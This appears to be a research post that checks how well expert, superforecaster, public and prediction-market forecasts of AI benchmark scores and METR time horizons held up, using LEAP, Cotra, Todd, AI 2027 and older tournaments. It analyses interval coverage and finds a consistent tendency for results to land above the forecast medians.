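After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute started a longer project, a panel it calls LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who have answered monthly surveys about AI since June 2025. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

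Perhaps few of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament knew much about machine learning. LEAP's panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry (20 of them at leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind), 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. These experts spend much less time on each forecast than the tournament's participants did. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of about six questions, most of which cover two or three dates.

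Most of the questions are about AI's effects, such as its share of US electricity use, and only a few concern benchmark scores. For a numerical question, each forecaster gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The 25th and 75th percentiles form a 50% interval, so one miss is very weak evidence of overconfidence, much weaker than a miss on one of the 90% intervals from 2021. The three percentiles also don't show how much probability a forecaster put on extreme results. If a result is far above her 75th percentile, she may have given it a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance.

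As in the tournament, the institute's group intervals leave out disagreement between members. Across all of LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. An interval that included both would be about 1.4 times as wide.

### FrontierMath, before and after the corrections

Participants in LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, forecast the highest score on FrontierMath by three dates. The question covered the original benchmark, Tiers 1 to 3, but not the harder Tier 4, which Epoch AI was adding at the time. The survey gave the best score so far as 19%, by OpenAI's o4-mini. The table gives each group's 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile.

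| Date | Experts | Public | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 23.3 / 31 / 41.3% | 20 / 27 / 35% | 40.7% |
| 1 January 2028 | 38 / 55 / 70% | 28 / 38 / 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 1 January 2031 | 51.6 / 75 / 93% | 36 / 50 / 65% | 94% by September 2026 |

The experts' interval for the start of 2026 contained the result with 0.6 points to spare, and superforecasters gave similar forecasts to the experts. The public's interval missed the result by 5.7 points. Allowing for disagreement would not have helped much, because it would have widened the range only to about 17% to 37%.

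In log-odds, the experts expected a rise of 0.65 from the starting score, and the actual rise was 1.07, about 1.7 times as much. On MATH in 2022, the actual rise was almost four times what the Hypermind crowd expected. Much of the experts' error arose in the last few weeks of 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 had scored 29% in August, which was still the record when Murphy and colleagues published their paper on 10 November. The experts' median of 31% was then only about two points too high, but the record rose by almost 12 points before the end of the year.

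LEAP did not ask about the end of 2026, but interpolating linearly in log-odds between the experts' medians for the start of 2026 and the start of 2028 gives an implied median of about 43%. Todd reports that the actual score had reached 94% by September 2026. That exceeded the experts' upper quartile for 2028 more than a year early and was one point above their upper quartile for 2031.

A score 24 points above the 75th percentile is more serious than an ordinary miss of a 50% interval. A normal curve fitted to the experts' quartiles for 2028 gives about a 5% chance of a score above 94%. The institute's own method fits a beta distribution, which rules out scores above 100%, and a rough version of that fit gives about 1%. Both figures depend on the shape of the upper tail, which nobody asked the experts to describe.

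The two later intervals may still be hard to score, because Epoch AI has changed the benchmark. On 12 June 2026 it released a new version that corrected errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The 94% presumably comes from this version. Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch AI alters the original problems, the institute will either commission a test on the April 2025 version or rule on the question with at least three outside experts.

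Whether an interval holds could depend on the version of the benchmark used. A system that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the recorded answer is wrong. If half of the faulty problems had wrong recorded answers, correct work could score at most about 79% on the old version. The experts' 2028 interval would probably still miss, but their 2031 interval, which runs to 93%, would hold.

In their written reasons, experts who expected high scores on FrontierMath cited the history of other tests, including the rise on MATH from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024. One noted that with enough computing power o3 or o4-mini might already be able to score well over 30%. Many of those who expected low scores thought the fastest progress was over. Some doubted that companies would keep working on a test with little commercial value, and one mathematician wrote that language models would never excel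 at complex mathematics. Another argument was that FrontierMath differed from earlier benchmarks because its problems were meant to be near the limit of what humans can do. Those who relied on the record of earlier tests forecast more accurately, as Lifland and Evans had concluded about MATH in 2022.

### Five problems out of fifteen

LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming contest problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

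Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as evidence that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. The benchmark's problems change every quarter, so later systems may score lower on later sets, but the question resolves to the best score, which will be at least 33%.

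PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reports that the best model in June 2025 had a contest rating of 2116, in the top 1.5% of human competitors. The benchmark's hard problems are rated above 3000. Under the usual rating formula, a competitor rated 2116 has less than a 1% chance of solving one of them, and the best model solved none.

A reader of the institute's post objected that the set GPT-5.2 attempted has only 15 hard problems. When the survey opened, the four best models had solved one each, or 6.7%, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two problems to those that some AI system could already solve. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the change in the record suggested.

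The objection is valid but limited. The median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two of the 15 problems, and the actual score was five, so the forecast was three problems too low. With so few problems, that score is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

A record on a small test also tends to rise through luck. Suppose ten systems each have a 14% chance of solving any given problem. Any one system would have only about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. If their results were independent, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one of the ten did so. A forecaster who correctly judged how good the systems were could still have forecast too low a record by ignoring the effect of luck. That effect is a reason to raise the median forecast for the best score as well as to widen the interval.

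Todd gives a different result, 53% by the end of 2025, without naming a source. He may have used the score for medium-difficulty problems, since the researchers who built the benchmark reported in June 2025 that the best model had scored 53% on those. Another system may instead have solved eight of the 15 hard problems, which is 53.3%, but this is less likely because the institute knew of nothing above 33% when it wrote its post after the survey had closed. The 14% forecast was too low in either case, and 33% is the safer figure to score it against.

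The institute's post gives only medians for 2026, so readers can't tell whether the typical expert's interval contained the result. The post shows wide disagreement about 2030, with a quarter of superforecasters expecting at least 60%.

### Forecasts of the 80% time horizon

METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench, also publishes what it calls time horizons. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and works out the task lengths at which the model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours should complete about four in five of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

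LEAP's eighth survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked participants to forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 and showed them a record of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

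The record had therefore passed the public's median with almost eight months left, and was within half an hour of the other two medians. Most of the answers had presumably come in by then. The institute's summary gave no quartiles, so only the medians can be compared. Time horizons have risen in jumps as companies released new models, and the record cannot fall, so the final result will almost certainly be above all three medians.

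The error came from the assumed rate of growth. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average rate since 2019. Assuming a doubling every four months would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours.

The experts also expected growth to slow sharply after 2026. At the rate their 2026 forecast implied, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the usual pattern in LEAP and the 2022 tournament.

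### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast on Planned Obsolescence of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Her median was 24 hours, and her 60% interval ran from 15 hours (20th percentile) to about 40 hours (80th percentile).

She later explained that the trend since 2019 would have produced somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Extending those two rates from Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives very different results.

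| Forecast of the longest 50% horizon by the end of 2026 | 20th percentile | Median or single value | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019, extended | | About 20 hours | |
| Trend since 2024, extended | | About 110 hours | |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Manifold traders, start of February 2026 | About 14 hours | About 20 hours | About 34 hours |

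The Manifold figures are interpolated from prices in *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a market where traders bet on whether the record would pass each of a series of thresholds. The traders' distribution was centred on the slower trend and a little narrower than Cotra's. A forecaster who thought the two trends equally likely would have needed an interval reaching past 100 hours. Cotra's interval ended well short of that, and the traders gave only a 5% chance to anything above 50 hours.

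Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. The slower trend predicted about 6 hours for that date and the faster one about 9. The estimate was above both predictions, but its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included both, so it could not show which trend was right.

Cotra nevertheless decided that her forecast was much too conservative. Writing again on Planned Obsolescence after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought it no longer plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the true horizon at the end of the year was over 100 hours, which is near the value from the faster trend. She did not rely only on METR's numbers. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. (By then she had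 joined METR, so she knew its tests well, but she was also scoring her own forecast before it was due.)

### Where METR's tasks run out

It may never be possible to score Cotra's forecast properly. METR estimates a model's 50% horizon by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding the length where the curve crosses 50%. To place that point accurately, METR needs tasks long enough that the model usually fails. Its set contained only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the longest took perhaps 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time and four of them reliably. METR had also guessed the human time for many of the long tasks instead of measuring it.

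A slightly better model succeeds at most of the long tasks too, so its curve crosses 50% beyond the range the tasks cover. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives the Mythos preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon remains measurable for longer because the curve crosses 80% at a much shorter task length, about three hours for the same model.

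In late 2025, traders on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) gave a 15% chance that the best 50% time horizon would be 16 hours or more, which would have required a doubling about every four and a half months. The Mythos result of "at least 16 hours" therefore fell at or above the 85th percentile of their distribution. Their 90th percentile was about 20 hours, so it is unclear whether the result fell within their 80% interval.

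The horizon has already passed Cotra's 20th percentile of 15 hours, so the result can't be below her interval. If the true horizon is over 100 hours, as she came to believe, it is far above the interval, but METR's tasks can't be used to confirm that. She had foreseen this problem, and her 80th percentile was for a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, which she thought would "in reality" be around 40 hours. If METR reports only a lower bound in December, forecasters with medians of 20 and 100 hours will both be able to claim that the result fits.

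New tasks would not fully solve the problem, because they would also change what was being forecast. Cotra pointed out that people working in parallel can finish a month-long project much faster than one person can, while a one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide. The time one person needs for a very long task may therefore be a poor guide to its difficulty. If so, the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

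### Cotra's other forecasts for 2026

In January Cotra also forecast a median score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks into one number. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. In September Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, two points below her median with almost four months left. The uncertainty in the index is larger than that gap. For example, Epoch AI gives the 2026 model GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7, with a range from 149.0 to 159.7.

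She thought an index of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, though she expected a slightly lower score of perhaps 80%. The 94% reported in September is well above that, but her estimate was for the version that still contained the faulty problems. Correcting them probably raised the scores, so part of the difference may not reflect AI progress.

Cotra's forecasts of the index and of the horizon may not have been consistent with each other. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon grows at the same rate, a rise from 154 to 169 means three doublings, from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 39 hours. That is near the top of her interval for the horizon, although she treated 169 as the middle outcome for the index.

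She also listed ten tasks and estimated the chance that AI would be able to do each by the end of the year, giving about 80% for five of them and about 20% for five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored them as of 13 August, with help from two AI models. AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game at least as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. She thought they were on track to make a coherent four-minute video and could not decide about organising a child's birthday party.

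Of the harder tasks, only publishing a paper in a top mathematics journal came close to being achieved. AI systems had proved a number of open results, but critics doubted that the systems could write up the proofs well enough for publication. Cotra thought AI systems were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But if her forecasts were well calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be achieved by the end of December, and the August scores are compatible with that.

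### Todd's five forecasts

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, joined LEAP in August 2025. In October 2026 he reviewed five of his forecasts and reported that three results were inside his intervals. The other two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much higher than he had expected. The three forecasts whose intervals contained the result were for an 80% horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 (with a range of about five to nine hours), the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, and AI companies' revenue.

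If Todd's intervals were the quartiles that LEAP asks for, three successes out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster should expect. But two of the three have not resolved. Todd counted the horizon forecast as on track and the revenue forecast as inside his interval, but both are for the end of 2026. Of the three forecasts that had a definite result by October, one held and two missed.

One of the misses may also be smaller than he thought. He said his FrontierMath forecast of 32% was for the end of 2026, but the LEAP question did not include that date, and the experts' median for 1 January 2026 was almost the same, at 31%. If he confused the dates, the relevant result is 40.7%, and his forecast was about nine points too low instead of 62. His LiveCodeBench Pro forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was higher than most participants', but GPT-5.2 had already scored ten points higher.

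Todd gave two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points instead of log-odds. He believed he had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his spring 2026 horizon forecast was nearly twice the LEAP medians.

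### AI 2027 ran ahead of events

Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. He estimated that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* also described faster progress than occurred. In February 2026 the project compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, its preliminary estimate was 75%.

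At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of change in the scenario takes about 18 months. The scenario appeared in April 2025, so the conditions it described for the end of 2026 would arrive around the end of 2027, or around August 2027 at 75% of the pace.

The combined figure depends on how the project averages its comparisons. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project thought the category averages were a better indicator than the figures for individual predictions.

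Progress on METR's 80% horizon was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. The intended forecast was therefore almost exactly right, while the published one was much too fast.

*AI 2027* is a single scenario with no probabilities attached to its numbers, so it cannot be judged too narrow or well calibrated. Todd noted that its authors considered it the most likely course of events and thought slower outcomes were more probable than faster ones. On that basis, events should have been slower than the scenario more than half the time. The comparison does show that forecasts did not have to underestimate AI progress. Even this scenario was too cautious on revenue, though. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's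 revenue was running at about $65 billion.

### Benchmark horizons and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that time horizons badly overstate how long a task AI can do in practice. He cites data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how often AI systems succeeded at real tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the task length was about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

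Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The difference for *AI 2027* was more than a hundredfold. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

Part of the discrepancy comes from how METR measures human time. Its figures are for generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem. Naam cites an estimate that someone who already knows the code may need only a tenth of the time, which would reduce the differences of 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. The remaining difference could reflect the messiness of real work, which Naam emphasises. Benchmarks favour tasks with a clear test of success, which work inside a company often lacks.

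His data are poor evidence about the benchmark forecasts. LEAP asked for the result on METR's tasks, and a forecast of that result can be accurate even if the result is a poor guide to office work. His multiples imply an extrapolated 80% horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's systems and six for Google's. Both are inside Todd's interval and far above the LEAP medians, but they are extrapolations, and the forecasts will resolve only on what METR measures. Even METR's published measurement of the Mythos preview is in some doubt, since Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours and METR gave 3 hours 6 minutes.

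Naam's extrapolated horizons are single values, like those in *AI 2027*. The only forecasts of 2026 benchmark results published with intervals were Cotra's and Todd's horizons and the Manifold distributions. AI Digest invited forecasts for the end of 2026 in a new edition of its survey, but nobody appears to have published interval coverage for it yet.

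## All the rounds together: how many intervals held and which way they missed

The table lists the seventeen group forecasts of benchmark scores that have a published interval and a date that has passed. It leaves out forecasts for later dates, even where the record is already above the interval. Including them would inflate the share of misses, because a miss on the high side can be known years early but a hit can't be confirmed until the forecast date. This rule excludes the Olympiad question from the 2022 persuasion tournament (XPT) and the LEAP panel's longer-range FrontierMath forecasts.

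| Forecaster and date | Outcome | Length (months) | Nominal level | Interval | Result against median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, September 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 9 | 90% | Missed | Above |
| Hypermind, September 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 9 | 90% | Missed | Above |
| Hypermind, September 2021 | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 9 | 90% | Held | Above |
| Hypermind, September 2021 | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, June 2022 | 9 | 90% | Held | Below |
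| Hypermind, August 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 10 | 90% | Held | Above |
| Hypermind, August 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 10 | 90% | Missed | Above |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 11 | 90% | Held | Below |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 11 | 90% | Held | Above |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | MATH, 2024 | About 20 | 90% | Held | Above |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | MMLU, 2024 | About 20 | 90% | Held | Above |
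| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | QuALITY, 2024 | About 20 | 90% | Held | Above |
| XPT experts, October 2022 | MATH, 2024 | About 20 | 90% | Held | Above |
| XPT experts, October 2022 | MMLU, 2024 | About 20 | 90% | Held | Above |
| XPT experts, October 2022 | QuALITY, 2024 | About 20 | 90% | Held | Above |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 6 | 50% | Held | Above |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 5 | 50% | Held | Above |
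| LEAP public, summer 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 5 | 50% | Missed | Above |

Some of these judgments are more certain than others. *AI forecasting one year in* and *AI forecasting two years in* show the Hypermind and Metaculus distributions as charts, so the first eight rows depend on where Steinhardt drew the result on them. The six XPT rows depend on reading the Forecasting Research Institute's percentages as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one.

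At least 21 other group forecasts have come due but can't be scored. Ten are the Hypermind results that Steinhardt never reported. Four are Metaculus forecasts from July 2022 for MATH and MMLU in 2024 and 2025, for which only the medians are available as numbers. Five are crowd forecasts in the AI Digest survey, which gives coverage figures for individuals but no interval for the group. The last two are the LEAP superforecasters' FrontierMath interval and Manifold's market on METR's time horizon, which METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" isn't precise enough to score.

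Eleven of the fourteen 90% intervals (79%) contained the result. A calibrated crowd with fourteen independent intervals would miss three or more 16% of the time, so that count alone is weak evidence of overconfidence. However, the superforecasters' intervals for MATH and MMLU only narrowly contained the results. At the 80% level they would have missed, and coverage would have been at most 64%. Two of the three 50% intervals contained the result.

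The results were far more lopsided around the forecast medians, with 15 of the 17 above. If the forecasts were unbiased and the outcomes independent, 15 or more would land above the median about once in 850 times.

### Counting linked outcomes once

The outcomes were not independent. The 17 rows contain only eleven different results, and GPT-4 alone produced two of those.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured the same problem in the evidence that forecasters work from. The audit collected 71 quantitative results published up to August 2026, and 52 of them, or 73.2%, came from METR's time-horizon tests. To put a number on the concentration, Costa squares each source's share of the results, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the total. The answer is 1.85. Sixteen sources appear in the record, but it is about as varied as one that drew equally on two.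 Repeated measurements from one programme share tasks and methods, so they can share errors as well, and Costa warns against treating them as independent replications. (The audit covers 62 systems that one author selected, so the percentages describe that sample and not the whole field.)

The same calculation works for the forecasts. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores all rise when someone releases a better language model, so results on those tests from the same year belong in one set. The results from the end of 2025 also belong in one set.

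| Linked outcomes | Rows | Share of intervals that held | Share of results above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and MMLU, June 2022 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, June 2022 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| MATH and MMLU, June 2023 | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, 2024 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| OSWorld and FrontierMath, end of 2025 (50% intervals) | 3 | 67% | 100% |

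By Costa's formula, the 17 rows are equivalent to about 4.3 equally represented sets. Averaging the five sets that have 90% intervals gives coverage of 75%, close to the 79% for the rows, but the standard error is about 19 points, so the result is consistent with both perfect calibration and coverage of little more than half. The average also depends on how the scores are grouped. Minerva and Chinchilla came from different laboratories, and counting their two scores as separate sets lowers the average to 63%.

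The evidence that medians were too low weakens even more. Results were mostly above the median in five of the six sets, which would happen by chance 11% of the time, far more often than one in 850. The tendency for results to land above the median is still the most consistent feature of the record.

Costa also recommends allowing for changes to the benchmark when judging forecasts. This could have mattered for OSWorld, which its developers replaced during the forecast year. But the Metaculus interval of 62.9% to 82.3% contains almost every plausible score on the old version, so the OSWorld row is the same with either version.

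### Individuals' intervals and an older tournament

Individual forecasters' intervals are counted separately here, and nearly all of them come from the survey analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Of the survey's 684 valid 80% intervals for benchmarks, 557 (81%) contained the result. Lifland missed with both of his 90% intervals for MATH and MMLU in 2022, and Steinhardt's two intervals for the same tests held in 2023. Adding those four gives 559 out of 688, which is still 81%.

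The survey's intervals may have been wide partly by accident. Epoch AI worked out that the highest possible average on RE-Bench is about 1.82, and some respondents forecast more than that. The analyst suspected that they hadn't considered the limit. Overlooking it would make their intervals extend too high, and such intervals are likely to contain the result in a year of fast progress.

The Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed is larger and older. It had 32 resolved questions about benchmark scores, and because the site kept the crowd's whole distribution, intervals can be scored at any level. The central 80% intervals contained 21 of the 32 results, or 66%. Eight results were above the interval and three below. The questions cover only 13 benchmarks and indices, at up to three dates each, and the share of results inside the interval is 63% if each benchmark or index is counted once.

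Twenty of the 32 results were clearly above the median, eight were below it, and four were almost exactly on it. Eight results were above their intervals, between the 92nd and 97th percentiles. These include the June 2021 results for Cityscapes and PASCAL-Context, whose correct percentiles are the 96th and 95th, not the 99th and 97th. Three results were below their intervals, all on questions where the record hadn't moved. Two of these were for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, and one was for WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries.

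### Were the intervals too narrow?

All four misses in the main table are high, which suggests a fault besides narrowness, since intervals that are only too narrow should miss on both sides. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a record can't fall. A low miss can happen only if the forecaster puts the bottom of the interval above the current record and progress then stalls.

The tournament's other 37 questions were about computing power, research papers and economic measures, where results could fall below the forecasts. The same crowd's 80% intervals contained 26 of the 37 results, or 70%, and the other eleven results all fell below their intervals. Coverage was about as poor as on the benchmarks, but most of the misses were in the opposite direction. Most likely, the crowd was generally overconfident and the subject determined the direction of the misses.

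Log-odds are a fairer scale than percentage points for measuring how much wider the failed intervals had to be. Qin and Andriushchenko, who took logarithms of both the intervals and the results before computing interval scores, note that such scores stay proper under any transformation that always increases, as the log-odds transformation does.

| Failed interval | Distance from median to result (points) | Distance in log-odds |
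|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH, June 2022 | 37.6 | 1.94 |
| Hypermind, MMLU, June 2022 | 10.4 | 0.45 |
| Hypermind, MMLU, June 2023 | 13.9 | 0.88 |
| LEAP public, FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 13.7 | 0.62 |

The LEAP public's interval reached 0.38 above its median, so its upper half would have had to be about 1.6 times as long to contain the result. The endpoints of the Hypermind intervals are unpublished, but another forecaster's widths can be used as a substitute. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt gave MATH a median of 73% and a 90th percentile of 90%, which is 1.20 higher in log-odds. Assuming a normal distribution in log-odds, the 95th percentile would be about 1.54 above the median.

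An interval with that upper half around Hypermind's medians would have comfortably contained both MMLU results. It would still have missed on MATH in 2022, because its top would have been about 40% and the score was 50.3%. It would also have been wide, reaching 86% for MMLU in 2022, 29 points above the median. Steinhardt chose his widths just after Minerva's results showed how far a score could jump, evidence that nobody in the 2021 contest had.

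If the tournament's distributions were close to normal, most of the intervals that fell below the result needed less stretching, and lengthening their upper halves by between 10% and 47% would have been enough. But at least some of the distributions weren't close to normal. For PASCAL-Context in June 2021, the crowd's upper quartile was 0.06 points above its median, and the result was 1.55 points above the median.

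Wider intervals seem to help overconfident forecasters in general. Qin and Andriushchenko asked language models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals on the same kind of numerical question. Coverage was too low at every level, but the models' scores improved at the higher levels as their intervals widened.

### Were they centred too low?

The natural test of this is to raise every forecast by the same amount. Eleven of the 17 rows have a known median and result, and the middle of the eleven gaps between them is 0.33 in log-odds, with the result above the median. Raising every forecast by that much would turn 70% into about 76%.

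The shift would have brought two of the four missed results inside their intervals. Hypermind's median for MMLU in 2022 would have risen to 65%, only 2.5 points below the result, and the same crowd's interval for Something Something v2 easily covered a gap of 2.3 points. The top of the LEAP public's interval would have risen from 35% to about 43%, which would have contained the 40.7% score. MMLU in 2023 would have been borderline, with the result still almost eight points above the median. The median for MATH in 2022 would have risen only to 17%, and the interval would still have missed the result.

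The shift would probably have turned one success into a miss. The crowd's median for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already too high, and the shift would have put it ten points above the result. On MMLU in the same contest, a gap of about that size put the result outside the interval. The other intervals that held would most likely still have held, including the six from the XPT, where every result was already above the median. The number of misses would have fallen from four to two or three.

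Larger shifts would have made more intervals miss. The shift of 0.88 needed to centre Hypermind's MMLU forecast for 2023 would have raised the bottom of the Metaculus OSWorld interval to 80%, above the result of 72.6%. The LEAP experts' interval for FrontierMath would have started at 42%, also above the result. Steinhardt's 80% interval for MATH in 2023, which was similar to the Metaculus crowd's, would have started at 75%, above the score of 69.6%.

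So the typical forecast was somewhat too low, and a small correction would have fixed it, but the MATH forecast for 2022 had a much larger error. Forecasters could not have applied the small correction at the time. The 0.33 comes from the same results it is supposed to explain, so it makes the shift look more effective than it is. The same correction might not suit the next round, since the gaps in the table vary so much.

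### Why did the later rounds do better?

Every 90% interval in the table that missed came from Hypermind. Since then, the XPT's intervals have contained the results, and the individual intervals in the 2025 survey did so almost exactly as often as stated. Forecasters may have learned to give adequate intervals, or these rounds may have been easier.

Forecast length doesn't explain why some rounds did better than others. Hypermind's three misses were on forecasts of nine or ten months, while the XPT groups were right on forecasts about twice as long. Prieto found no strong evidence that the tournament crowd did worse on longer questions. The crowd's 80% intervals for benchmarks contained 7 of 11 results after four to nine months, 6 of 10 after about a year, and 8 of 11 after 22 months. Over those three periods, the number of results above the interval fell from four to three to one, while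 the number below it rose from none to one to two. Forecasters seem to have allowed for hardly any progress over a few months but some over two years.

These results provide little evidence about forecasts longer than two years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. If so, a single benchmark will seldom last long enough to check a four-year forecast, except by showing that the score reached the ceiling early, as it did on MATH.

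Self-selection is a better explanation, at least for the survey. Its respondents followed AI closely, and most of them gave no valid interval. But Hypermind's participants also volunteered, in their case for money, and they had the worst results.

The best predictor of how well a round did is how recently its forecasters had seen a jump in scores. The 2021 crowd made its MATH forecast before any team with a large model had reported a serious attempt. The Metaculus crowd of July 2022 had just seen Minerva's score, and its interval held. The XPT provides almost a controlled comparison, because the same superforecasters answered the same question twice. Their first upper limit for MATH would have failed within a year, but the one they gave after taking Minerva's score into account held. In the survey, people who had seen o3's score came closer on FrontierMath than those who had not.

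Apart from Hypermind's MMLU forecast of August 2022, where the relevant news was easy to miss among the results for science subjects, the pattern is fairly clear. It suggests that the forecasters' intervals were adequate in the year or two after a surprise, but it gives no reason to expect them to contain the next surprise.

An interval is also more likely to contain the result when scores are already near the 100% ceiling. In 2021 the best MATH score was 6.9%, which left 93 points above it where the result could fall. By the XPT's final stage a model had already scored 75.2% on MMLU, which left only 25 points, so an interval of moderate width covered much more of the possible range.

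### Causes that could apply to every round

Hypermind's cap on spread and the survey's outdated starting scores each affected one group of forecasters, but other explanations could apply to all groups.

One possible reason for forecasts being too low is that forecasters think in percentage points, while progress is steadier in log-odds. Todd gives this as a reason for his own low forecasts. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds the rises are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20, so treating doublings as equal works well for low scores. It doesn't work for higher scores, where doubling from 40% to 80% is a rise of 1.79. Costa adds some evidence for the log-odds scale by comparing six models that had taken both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A one-unit difference between models on MMLU went with a difference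 of 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro when scores were in log-odds, and 1.31 when they were in percentage points. Six models are very few, and Costa says the comparison can't show that log-odds are uniquely correct.

Forecasting in log-odds doesn't guarantee the right rate of improvement, though. Hypermind's 2021 medians for MATH were already close to a straight line in log-odds, but they rose far too slowly. In 2025 the gains in log-odds ranged from about 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, measured from o3's 71.7%, to about 2.1 on Cybench and OSWorld. Extending the trend in MATH scores from 2021 to June 2022 for another year would have given a forecast of 85% in percentage points and 88% in log-odds. The result was 69.6%, so the log-odds forecast would have been slightly further off.

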